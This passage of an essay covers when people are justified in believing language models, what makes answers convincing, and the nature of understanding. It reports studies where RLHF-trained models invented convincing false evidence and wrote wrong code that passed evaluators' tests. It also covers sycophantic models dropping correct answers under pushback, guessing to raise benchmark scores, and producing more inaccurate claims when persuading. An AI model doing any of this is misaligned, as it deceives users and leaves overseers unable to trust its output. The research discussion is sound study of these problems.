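The signal rose with the agreement among the answers, although every answer was wrong. The overall correlation was modest, at 0.24, and only 31 questions fell in the top group. Koriat found much the same pattern in people, who feel sure that Sydney is Australia's capital when little else comes to mind. Fu and colleagues did not run the test on an untrained version of the model, so it is unclear whether the training produced the effect.

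Nearby text also changed the signal. On 1,460 questions, the average signal was 0.60 when the model saw only the question, and it answered 41% correctly. Adding unrelated words cut the signal to 0.18, though accuracy rose slightly, to 42%. Adding related but false sentences raised the signal to 0.77, while accuracy fell to 40%. If a user pastes a misleading article into her question, the model could therefore signal more confidence in an answer that is no better.

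The signal can also become less reliable when a model learns new facts. When the researchers trained seven models on new facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but in six the signal became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In one, Qwen2.5-3B, it fell almost to chance. The researchers then trained the models on the signal itself, which made it better in all seven than it had been at the start. So a developer who tests a model's self-knowledge has to test it again after changing the model.

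These results show that models have some capacity to report on their own knowledge. But the reports vary with familiarity and agreement as well as with accuracy, so a confident answer still needs some other check.

### Accurate answers and reliable processes

A reliabilist would also object to the claim that Epistemia persists "even when accurate", because the phrase covers two different situations. A single accurate answer may be a lucky guess, like William's belief about the coin, and the reliabilist agrees that a lucky guess justifies nothing. But on Goldman's theory, a process that yields mostly true answers can justify beliefs regardless of how it works inside, as it does for chicken-sexers.

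*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google researchers, holds in a footnote that an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding the truth or intending anything, so long as it reliably tracks the truth.

Defenders of Epistemia could answer that reliability without evaluation is fragile, because patterns in text that match the world today may later stop matching it, and nothing in the system would detect the change. This worry is serious, but it concerns how reliable the process is and in what conditions, which a reliabilist already has to ask. Quattrociocchi and colleagues end by calling for tests of the "reliability of the *pipeline*" that delivers the answers. Such tests would matter much less if even a reliable pipeline could not justify anyone's belief.

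People accept a finished answer instead of judging for themselves whenever they look up a distance in an atlas, and that doesn't make their beliefs about distances unjustified. The same reply applies to critics, who could also say that the real harm of a language model is to the user, who stops judging for herself. Somebody did measure the distances in the atlas, whereas nobody may have examined the particular sentence a model has just produced, or a new protein structure from AlphaFold. In those two cases, people have to evaluate the process by its results on other questions.

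An evidentialist would still say that the user's belief is unjustified if she has no evidence of those results, however good the model is. Even a reliabilist would say that she may have a defeater if she has read that chatbots often invent dates for obscure bridges and has just asked about one.

### Why models make up facts

A language model can use the same procedure to answer correctly about the Sydney Harbour Bridge and incorrectly about a footbridge. Adam Kalai and colleagues explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They begin with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow patterns, and a model can learn them from similar cases, as it learns spelling. Other facts, such as a stranger's birthday, are arbitrary. Nobody can work out a birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model can learn it only if the training text includes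 it.

A simple estimate shows how often this will happen. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences that each give the opening date of a footbridge. Of these, 800 are about bridges mentioned several times, and 200 are about bridges mentioned only once. If we remove one sentence at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only mention of its bridge, in which case none of the other 999 gives that bridge's opening date.

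A new question drawn from the same mix of bridges is much like the removed sentence, so about 20% of such questions will concern bridges that the text never mentions. A model that always names a day will nearly always be wrong about these, because there are thousands of possible days. Its error rate will therefore be about 20%, even if it has learnt everything in the text perfectly. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the method of using what has appeared once to estimate what is missing.

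Fu and colleagues summarise the general result as a lower bound on a calibrated model's errors, set by rare facts. The bound applies to models that answer from what they learnt in training. A model that searches an archive or declines to answer can make fewer errors. Errors will be more frequent if users mostly ask about obscure bridges, because these make up a larger share of their questions than of the training text.

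This explanation predicts that errors will be common where facts are arbitrary and rarely mentioned, and less common where a fact appears many times. That makes it more informative than the view that invented content is a model's normal state and accurate content a coincidence. However, a model will also learn a mistake that appears many times.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers could train a model after this first stage to decline when it is unsure, but that most tests for comparing models give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing on such a test can raise a model's score but never lower it.

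Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and each can answer 60 of the questions correctly without guessing. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets four right, while the other leaves them unanswered.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Usual score | Score if each error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |
| Model that declines | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

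The usual score ranks the guessing model higher, even though only 64% of its answers are true and all of the other model's are. The guessing model is the less reliable process by Goldman's truth ratio, which counts only the beliefs that a process produces. A refusal produces no belief in the answer, so the other model's refusals don't lower its ratio.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in the instructions. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold *t*, an error should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a chance *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

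*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points. A model with a 90% chance of being right can expect to gain 0.6 points by answering, and one with a 30% chance can expect to lose 1.8.

This works only if the model has some usable signal of how likely it is to be right. Fu and colleagues used similar rewards and penalties in the last of three training stages. The original model classified 68% of the questions it got wrong as ones it could answer. The first two stages, which taught it new facts and trained the signal directly, reduced this to 48%, and the rewards and penalties reduced it to 43%. Over all three stages, however, the share of correctly answered questions that the model classified as ones it couldn't answer rose from 12% to 18%.

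### Choosing the process type

A user who wants to know whether her belief came from a reliable process has to decide how to describe that process. "Asking a chatbot", "asking this model about medicine" and "asking this model, with search, about an obscure person" may all describe the same event, yet they can have very different error rates. This is the generality problem again, but the error rates differ more between descriptions than they did for the woman looking at a maple tree.

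Even "general knowledge" is too broad a category. Fu and colleagues tested the original Qwen2.5-7B on several standard collections of factual questions, and it answered 67% correctly in one, 53% in another and 38% in a third. The commercial models that Park and colleagues tested got between 85% and 93% on trivia, but those figures do not show how the models would do on the other collections, let alone on a patient's symptoms.

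An older experiment shows how far apart the rates can be for one model. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-4o 200 questions from each of three collections and asked it to state its confidence. They then repeated the questions with a passage that supported the right answer, and again with a passage in which they had replaced the sentences with conflicting ones.

| | Stated confidence, no passage | Correct, no passage | Correct, supporting passage | Correct, conflicting passage |
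|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 93% | 73% | 92% | 68% |
| Trivia | 92% | 94% | 96% | 86% |
| Arithmetic problems | 92% | 24% | 97% | 17% |

Newer models, which write out long reasoning first, do far better on this kind of arithmetic. The table still shows why a user can't define the process simply as "believing this model when it is about 92% confident". That process was highly reliable on trivia, but about three-quarters of the beliefs it produced on arithmetic would have been false.

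The passages matter because a model with search also answers from passages, but has to find them itself. In Goldman's terms, answering from a passage may be only *conditionally* reliable, since the answers are mostly true when the passage is sound. If the question is about an obscure person, the search may return a page about somebody else with the same name, and the answer will then match the page but be false. "This model with search" is therefore still too broad a description of the process, because its reliability depends on what there is to find.

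How often a model is right can depend on which answer it gives. In the study of news sites, GPT-4o mini called a third of the reliable sites unreliable and recognised at least 85% of the unreliable ones. Its "reliable" verdicts were therefore right at least 83% of the time, and its "unreliable" verdicts at most 73% of the time. These figures depend on the sample, in which about half the sites were unreliable. If most of the sites had been reliable, a larger share of its "unreliable" verdicts would have been wrong.

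A user can make some progress by considering only descriptions that she can apply before she knows whether the answer is true. This rules out "questions this model gets right", which is perfectly reliable but can't be applied in advance. She can apply "dates of local footbridges, without search" and record how often the model gets them right. If the error rate is much higher for bridges built before 1900, she should stop using the broader description for those. Eventually the descriptions become so narrow that she has too few cases to count, and she has to accept a broader one.

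Conee and Feldman would say, fairly, that this does not solve their problem. They asked which process type determines whether her belief is justified, and this tells her only which figure to rely on given her evidence. Two users with different records might choose different types for the same answer. But that seems right for the practical question of how far to trust a model, since the user with the better record is in a better position to judge.

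### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán has developed a form of reliabilism for processes of this kind, called *computational reliabilism*. He and Nico Formanek set it out in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which was about scientific computer simulations. A climate simulation may involve too many calculations for anyone to follow from beginning to end. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can still be justified in believing its results if the simulation is a reliable process.

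Scientists also need a way to tell whether a simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek name four kinds of support. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations. They can test whether the results hold when the assumptions change. They can also consider how well similar methods have worked before and draw on the judgement of experts.

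This is hard to apply to language models. A simulation usually begins from equations that scientists have independent reasons to accept, such as those for the flow of air. No such equations determine the right answer to a question about a footbridge, so there is much less to check before looking at the model's answers. People can compare the answers with known facts, but success on one subject is only limited evidence of reliability on another. The second kind of support is also in doubt, because a few unrelated words were enough to change the signal of knowing in Fu and colleagues' experiment. A model's track record supports its answers only if the developer leaves the model unchanged or tests it again after each change.

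Under computational reliabilism, a good track record that other people can inspect shows that answers of a certain kind are usually true, but it doesn't trace any particular answer to its source. A user with such a record may be well justified in believing a model's statement that a footbridge opened in 1911, yet have no document from that year to show a historian who asks where the date came from.

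## What makes people believe a model's answer

Few people keep a record of how often a chatbot is right on a given subject. Most have only the answer itself, so they judge it by its length, tone, citations and arguments. Researchers have measured how much these features affect readers' belief, and sometimes whether they correlate with the answer being correct.

### The reader's confidence and the model's

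When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, the software computes a probability for each option. Researchers often treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, which users normally don't see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with the confidence of people who saw only what the model wrote.

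In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, with answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions with answers from a version of GPT-4o. The researchers got that model's confidence by asking it whether its own answer was true.

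AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the readers' scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful, but hardly any of it reached the readers.

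Readers also overestimated how accurate the multiple-choice answers were. This is partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so the models got only about half of them right. Anyone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have expected too much. But that doesn't explain the low AUC, because a reader who expects too much of every answer can still rate the right ones higher than the wrong ones.

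### Length and hedging

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 other people explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Each began with words such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. The long explanations had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, and the short ones had a median of 34. The rest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

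People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could be due to chance. Most participants were not experts in the subjects. Length may be less misleading for people who can check what it adds, as a physicist might find the mistake in a long explanation of a physics problem.

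The statements of confidence also had a strong effect. Readers trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. The wording carried no information in this experiment, because the researchers had assigned it without regard to the model's confidence.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording did match, using only the responses to explanations that happened to sound about as sure as the model was. In those responses, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than it had with the usual explanations. The same three or four words are therefore a useful warning only if they are connected to the model's chance of being right, and a reader can't tell from the words whether they are.

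### Citations

A citation seems to lead back to the evidence, which may reassure a reader even if she never follows it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, a study of 303 people run in March 2024. Each participant asked ten questions of their own on a website and received ChatGPT's answers, cut to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the links were the top search results for the answer, while for others the researchers took links at random from earlier participants' questions.

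On a scale from 1 to 10, the average trust rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation raised trust slightly, and four more made no detectable difference.

Ding and colleagues also report that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. In the main analysis, citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.13. Each of the first two figures has a standard error of about 0.09, so the gain could easily be chance. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) repeat the finding in *Epistemic Alignment* and take it to suggest that users rarely check whether a source matches the claim.

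The penalty for random citations is hard to explain. The citations appeared only as numbers, and participants had to hover over one to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For the other answers, they could not tell whether the links were relevant, so much of the difference may come from which people happened to be in each group. The safest conclusion is that people trusted answers with citations a little more, mostly without looking at the citations.

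Participants who looked at the citations tended to give lower trust ratings. People who already doubt an answer have more reason to look, so this does not show that looking reduced their trust. When they looked at random citations, their average rating was 7.55, not significantly different from the rating for answers without citations. But finding an irrelevant link did not lower their trust in the next few answers.

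A citation that a reader hasn't opened is evidence for a claim only to the extent that systems usually cite pages that support their claims. Nobody in this experiment had to open a cited page, so the results cannot show what people would do if they read one.

Participants also trusted answers more when the question was political, by about 0.3 points. Ding and colleagues suspect that people had framed these questions to fit their own views. If so, the answers were more plausible to them without necessarily being more accurate.

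### How training rewards convincing answers

Developers often train models on people's preferences. A rater sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second system, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It favours true answers only as far as raters can recognise them. If a rater misses an error and approves the answer, training rewards it as if it were correct.

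Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A rater notices the errors in 20 of the wrong answers but misses them in the other 20, so he approves 80 answers, and 75% of those are right. Training could raise his approval rate by correcting the 20 noticeable errors or by making them harder to notice. If it only hid the errors, he would approve all 100 answers, and only 60% of them would be right. The model would be as accurate as before, but no one could use his approval to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

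*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarises earlier research in which preference training made answers longer, because people preferred longer answers, and length accounted for much of the measured improvement. Raters may have been responding to the same cue as participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, where longer answers raised confidence without improving judgement.

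In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that training could make errors harder to notice. They trained small models either to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, or to write a computer program. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

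Wen and colleagues trained two reward models for the reading task, one on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two easy tests, to imitate the checks people usually make.

| Task and reward | Increase in outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
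|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, for its wrong answers, and its arguments were less often contradictory. The wrong programs were harder to read, but they passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

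Later work has cast doubt on how much these figures show about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model never received the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

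Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with general preferences. They used a newer model, gave both systems the full passages and made a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the shortened passages instead, the newer model learnt little, but the original pattern, in which the reward rose as accuracy fell, did not return.

They had enough computing power to test only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the part with human judges. They also accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore still good evidence of what can happen when the reward is unconnected to the truth, but poor evidence of how often it happens when the raters and the model have the information they need.

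### Agreeing with the user

A model can also win approval by agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. This differs from arguing well for a false answer, because a sycophantic answer needs no argument if the user already believes it. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study never told the model their opinions, so it could not have won their approval by agreeing with them.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a chemistry model's answers back to it with a message saying the answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned between 22% and 32% of its correct answers but corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. It abandoned correct answers most often after preference training.

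If such a model had got 40 of 100 questions right and was then told that every answer was wrong, it would lose between 9 and 13 right answers and gain about 4. So when a user objects to an answer and the model changes it, she learns very little about whether her objection was sound. If she takes the new answer as independent confirmation, she is like Jill in Siegel's example, who starts a rumour and then hears it back from someone else.

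A user can avoid much of a model's sycophancy by not revealing which answer she favours. This precaution would not help against a well-argued falsehood, which might convince even someone with no prior opinion.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Experiments on political persuasion have tested far more people, but their measures differ slightly because a policy isn't true or false in the way a date is. Researchers measure how much people's opinions change and, separately, how many of the model's supporting claims are accurate.

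*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom who discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared several persuasion strategies, such as telling stories and appealing to moral values. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

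The researchers then used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the more persuasive settings usually produced less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%.

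In the most persuasive settings, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The averages across the study were 5.6 claims per conversation and 16% inaccurate. A listener in the most persuasive settings would therefore hear six or seven false claims instead of about one, but also about 15 true ones instead of five.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made inaccurate claims slightly more often but did not become more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also showed no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to supply 25 facts on a narrow subject runs out of accurate ones.

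Two kinds of training affected persuasion and accuracy differently. Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive of several replies made two open models, one small and one large, 2.3 points more persuasive on average but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate but not detectably more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports instead that training on persuasive examples increased the attitude change a model produced by a modest 0.30 standard deviations, and that preference training added nothing. That study was not preregistered, so it is too early to say which kind of training matters more.

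In a preprint first released in June 2026 and since revised, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more.

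The models seem to have been more persuasive because they said more. They wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Confident wording did not explain the models' advantage. They used fewer hedges than people but also fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for both did not change the result.

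Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. With so few groups, that difference is weak evidence, but the participants' ratings also suggest that accuracy mattered little. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". People felt they had learnt as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

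It is less clear why making more claims is more persuasive. In a 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular person, or that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. That last inference would be a mistake if the number depends mainly on how fast the persuader can write. A person who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes has little chance to check them.

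Five to ten months later, the shift produced by the models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid and had agreed to a long conversation, so the figures do not measure how far a chatbot would move people who can leave the conversation whenever they like.

### When belief and doubt are useful

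People can benefit from believing a model. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants who saw GPT-3.5's answers got 51% of the multiple-choice questions right. In earlier research, unaided online workers without specialist knowledge scored about 35% on similar questions. The comparison is rough because the people and the questions were different, but it suggests that following even a mediocre model can be better than guessing.

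*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023) found that people who judged claims without help had low confidence, which was reasonable because they were mostly guessing. With retrieved passages or a model's explanations, their confidence rose on the claims they judged correctly, but it was also above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, on those they got wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 preprint cites experiments in which conversations with models persuaded people to give up conspiracy beliefs, and others in which they persuaded people to adopt them.

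In these experiments, the model's probability helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, as did hedges that matched that probability. Longer explanations did not help, nor did confident wording chosen without regard to the probability, or the feeling of having learnt something. Readers who did not look at a citation could not tell whether its source was relevant or random.

General distrust of a model is a poor substitute for a cue that indicates whether a particular answer is right. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants could replace the model's answer with their own, and did so about 18% of the time. Their own answers were right in 33% of these cases, whereas the model's would have been right in 39%. They therefore lost about one right answer per 100 questions by overruling the model.

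Their doubts had some basis, however. The models were right about half the time overall, so 39% means that people tended to overrule them on questions where they were weaker. The participants did not know enough to do better. Hedges that matched the models' confidence helped people recognise doubtful answers but not choose correct ones, since learning that one of four options is probably wrong still leaves three to choose from.

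## Understanding and the sense of understanding

People often ask a language model why something happened, hoping to understand it. Understanding something means grasping how its parts depend on one another. Someone who understands it can infer, predict and explain things that she could not if she had merely accepted a true statement about it. Understanding, like knowing, comes with a feeling, and a clear explanation can produce that feeling in a reader who can't use the explanation to infer, predict or explain anything else.

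### Why the house burned down

*Testifying Understanding* quotes the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who imagines a father who knows that faulty wiring burned down his house. His young son asks why it burned down, and the father tells him. The boy now knows the cause, because he heard it from someone who knows. But he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he hardly understands why the house burned.

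The boy is missing something like this. A loose connection resists the current more than a sound one does, and it gives off heat at a rate equal to the current squared times the resistance. If a heater draws 12 amps through a connection with a resistance of half an ohm, the connection gives off 12² × 0.5 = 72 watts, a little more than an old-fashioned light bulb, inside a wooden wall. Someone who grasps this can work out, without being told, that at 6 amps the connection would give off 18 watts, a quarter as much, and that it would stay cold if nothing on the circuit were switched on.

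The boy's knowledge is isolated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can know that it is raining while knowing very little about why, but the things people try to understand have connected parts. For this reason some scholars think that *episteme*, the Greek word usually translated as "knowledge", is closer to "understanding". That would fit the *Meno*, where a true opinion becomes *episteme* only when a person grasps why it is true.

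### What grasping involves

Philosophers agree more on using the word "grasp" to describe understanding than on what the word means. Jonathan Kvanvig says that a person who understands a subject grasps the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about it. Stephen Grimm compares this to having a map of what depends on what, with variables that can take different values. The person must be able to anticipate how changing one variable would change the others, or leave them as they were, and not just agree that the map is correct.

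Alison Hills describes the same ability as a kind of control. A man may believe, on someone's word, that it is right to give to charity because people owe help to the very needy. If he has only a dim sense of how that reason supports giving, he can repeat it but can't draw further conclusions from it, such as whether it also applies to a charity that restores paintings.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) treats understanding as an ability that people can demonstrate by controlling a thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining it. Each of these abilities comes in degrees. Other things being equal, a mechanic who can repair ten kinds of engine failure understands engines better than one who can repair two.

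Emily Sullivan questions whether this separates understanding from ordinary knowledge, since knowledge also involves abilities. A driver knows a traffic light is red only if she would have got the colour right had it been different. Knowledge does seem to involve abilities, but the driver only has to keep track of one thing, whereas a person who understands the fire can say what would have happened if any of several things had been different.

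It is also unclear how much a person must be able to do to count as understanding something. Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, observes that a novice who memorises the laws behind a rainbow no more understands rainbows than someone who has memorised one grandmaster game understands how to win at chess. But he thinks it is too strict to require people to solve problems with a theory. A reader can follow an explanation of why aeroplanes stay up and still be unable to derive anything from it. That seems right about calculations, but it would be odd to say that she understood the explanation if she had no idea whether slowing down would make the plane more or less likely to stay up.

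### Useful falsehoods and lucky truths

Newman accepts that a person who understands something must have beliefs about it that are at least approximately true. By this standard, the chemist Joseph Priestley did not understand combustion, because he explained it with phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Newton did understand ballistics, although his mechanics is strictly false.

Catherine Elgin argues that understanding does not have to be *factive*, which means that it does not require truth. *Elgin on understanding* (Gordon, 2019) examines the version of this view in her book *True Enough* (2017). The best cases for it are idealisations, descriptions that scientists use despite knowing they are false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. It correctly implies that halving the volume of a thin gas at a constant temperature will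 roughly double its pressure. A student who reasons with the law seems to understand gases better than one who refuses to use it because no such molecules exist.

A defender of truth can answer that the student believes only that thin gases behave almost as if the description were true, which they do. This answer works as long as she knows where the idealisation stops being useful. If she thinks that molecules really are points, she will wrongly expect the law to hold for a gas that is about to turn into liquid. So a person can use false descriptions to understand something, but the conclusions she is prepared to draw from them still have to be about right.

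Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can gain understanding by luck. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every error in a bad history of the Comanche into a truth. He thinks she could understand Comanche history, since her picture of it is correct and connected. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, holds that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that Gettier cases can be constructed for it too. Pritchard takes a middle position. He thinks a woman who happens to consult the only truthful source about a house fire can understand why the house burned, but does not know why, because she could so easily have been misled.

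A reader of a bad history cannot tell that her picture of events is correct from how well its parts fit together, because errors can fit together just as well. A neighbour who understands how loose wiring starts fires knows how a house fire *could* have started, but he may be wrong about a particular fire that a cigarette started. Similarly, a language model asked why a footbridge collapsed might accurately explain how vibration can bring one down, even if that bridge never fell. The mechanics would be worth learning, but they would not be evidence of a collapse.

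### Whether one person can give it to another

Testimony can give a hearer knowledge, but many philosophers doubt that it can give her understanding. Linda Zagzebski holds that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope the student acquires it. Hills thinks understanding is an ability, and people usually cannot pass on abilities by talking.

*Testifying Understanding* replies that some understanding is easy, either for everyone or for a particular person. For example, a spectator at a baseball game asks why the pitcher deliberately let a batter go to first base, and a friend explains that this batter is very good and the next one is poor. If the spectator already follows the game, she surely understands at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an even simpler case, in which someone late to a meeting explains why with one word, "traffic".

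These examples are convincing, but they work because the hearer already knows nearly everything she needs to. She knows what roads and meetings are and how a road can make someone late for a meeting, and the word supplies the one missing piece. The same sentence about faulty wiring would let an electrician understand the fire but would only give the boy something to repeat. Whether a written explanation gives understanding therefore depends on who is reading it.

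### The feeling and its uses

A reader who feels that she understands is a more troublesome case than the boy, who probably knows that he doesn't. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, J. D. Trout (2002) argues that both scientists and laypeople treat this feeling as a sign that an explanation is good. In his view, the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and comes partly from overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that one would have expected it. A woman who hears that wiring caused the fire may feel that this makes perfect sense, but she might have felt the same if she had heard that it was a cigarette.

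Ylikoski thinks Trout's evidence is weaker than it looks, because it concerns overconfidence in general and not how people judge explanations. Some psychologists have also criticised the claim that people are generally overconfident. But Ylikoski agrees that the sense of understanding is fallible and that people easily mistake it for understanding.

People don't have time to investigate every question fully, so they need some sign that they have thought about it enough. C. Thi Nguyen (2021) suggests in *The Seductions of Clarity* that they often use confusion as a signal to keep thinking and a sense of clarity as a signal to stop. If so, anyone who can make an idea feel clear can get people to stop thinking about it before they find what is wrong with it.

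Faking clarity requires imitating what real understanding makes easy, such as categorizing things, seeing connections, and producing explanations and passing them on. A conspiracy theory does all of this, giving its believers a ready explanation for any event and a category for every person. Its inventor has an advantage over an honest researcher because he can make the theory as simple as he likes without keeping it accurate. Nguyen's other example, the Human Development Index, involves no bad intentions. It reduces a country's quality of life to a single number for sensible administrative reasons, but the resulting ranking can feel much more informative than it is.

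Nguyen offers the idea about stopping as a plausible hypothesis, supported mainly by how much it would explain. It explains why an oversimplified account can mislead careful people, who may be using a reasonable shortcut that somebody has learnt to exploit.

Trout thinks scientists should disregard the feeling of understanding and rely on prediction and testing. Nguyen thinks this may be good advice for science, which can take generations, but not for someone who has to decide within days how to vote. The feeling is also useful. Ylikoski describes Frank Keil's suggestion that it gives people the confidence to try things, and that its absence sensibly holds them back. Satisfying one's curiosity is also pleasant, which is part of why people study anything.

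This is a good defence of having the feeling, but these benefits all depend on the feeling being right fairly often. A student who gets as much pleasure from a neat false theory as from a true one has as much reason to look for more neat false theories as for true ones. As with Carneades's impressions, how thoroughly we test a feeling of clarity should depend on what is at stake.

### How a zipper works

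The best-known evidence on how often the feeling is wrong comes from experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the method. Participants first learnt to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They used it to rate their understanding of how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

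Rozenblit and Keil had people re-rate their understanding several times during the study. Ylikoski reports that the ratings dropped strongly each time and that people were often shocked by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as national capitals, for the plots of films, and for procedures such as cooking pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) later studied the illusion in children, with 48 from each of three school grades, the youngest in kindergarten.

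Keil proposed several reasons for the difference. A person looking at a bicycle can work out a good deal from what she sees, and may mistake this for knowledge she already had. She may also understand one level of a machine, such as what the brakes are for, and assume that she understands the levels below. Language encourages this assumption. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, a person who asks how a wireless speaker "works" usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio carries sound. Finally, people seldom have to explain how things work, so they rarely find out that they can't, whereas someone who can't name a capital city finds out immediately.

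Later experiments have repeated the basic result but made it harder to interpret. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained and also for the other five, so trying to explain a zipper, for example, made people less sure that they understood helicopters.

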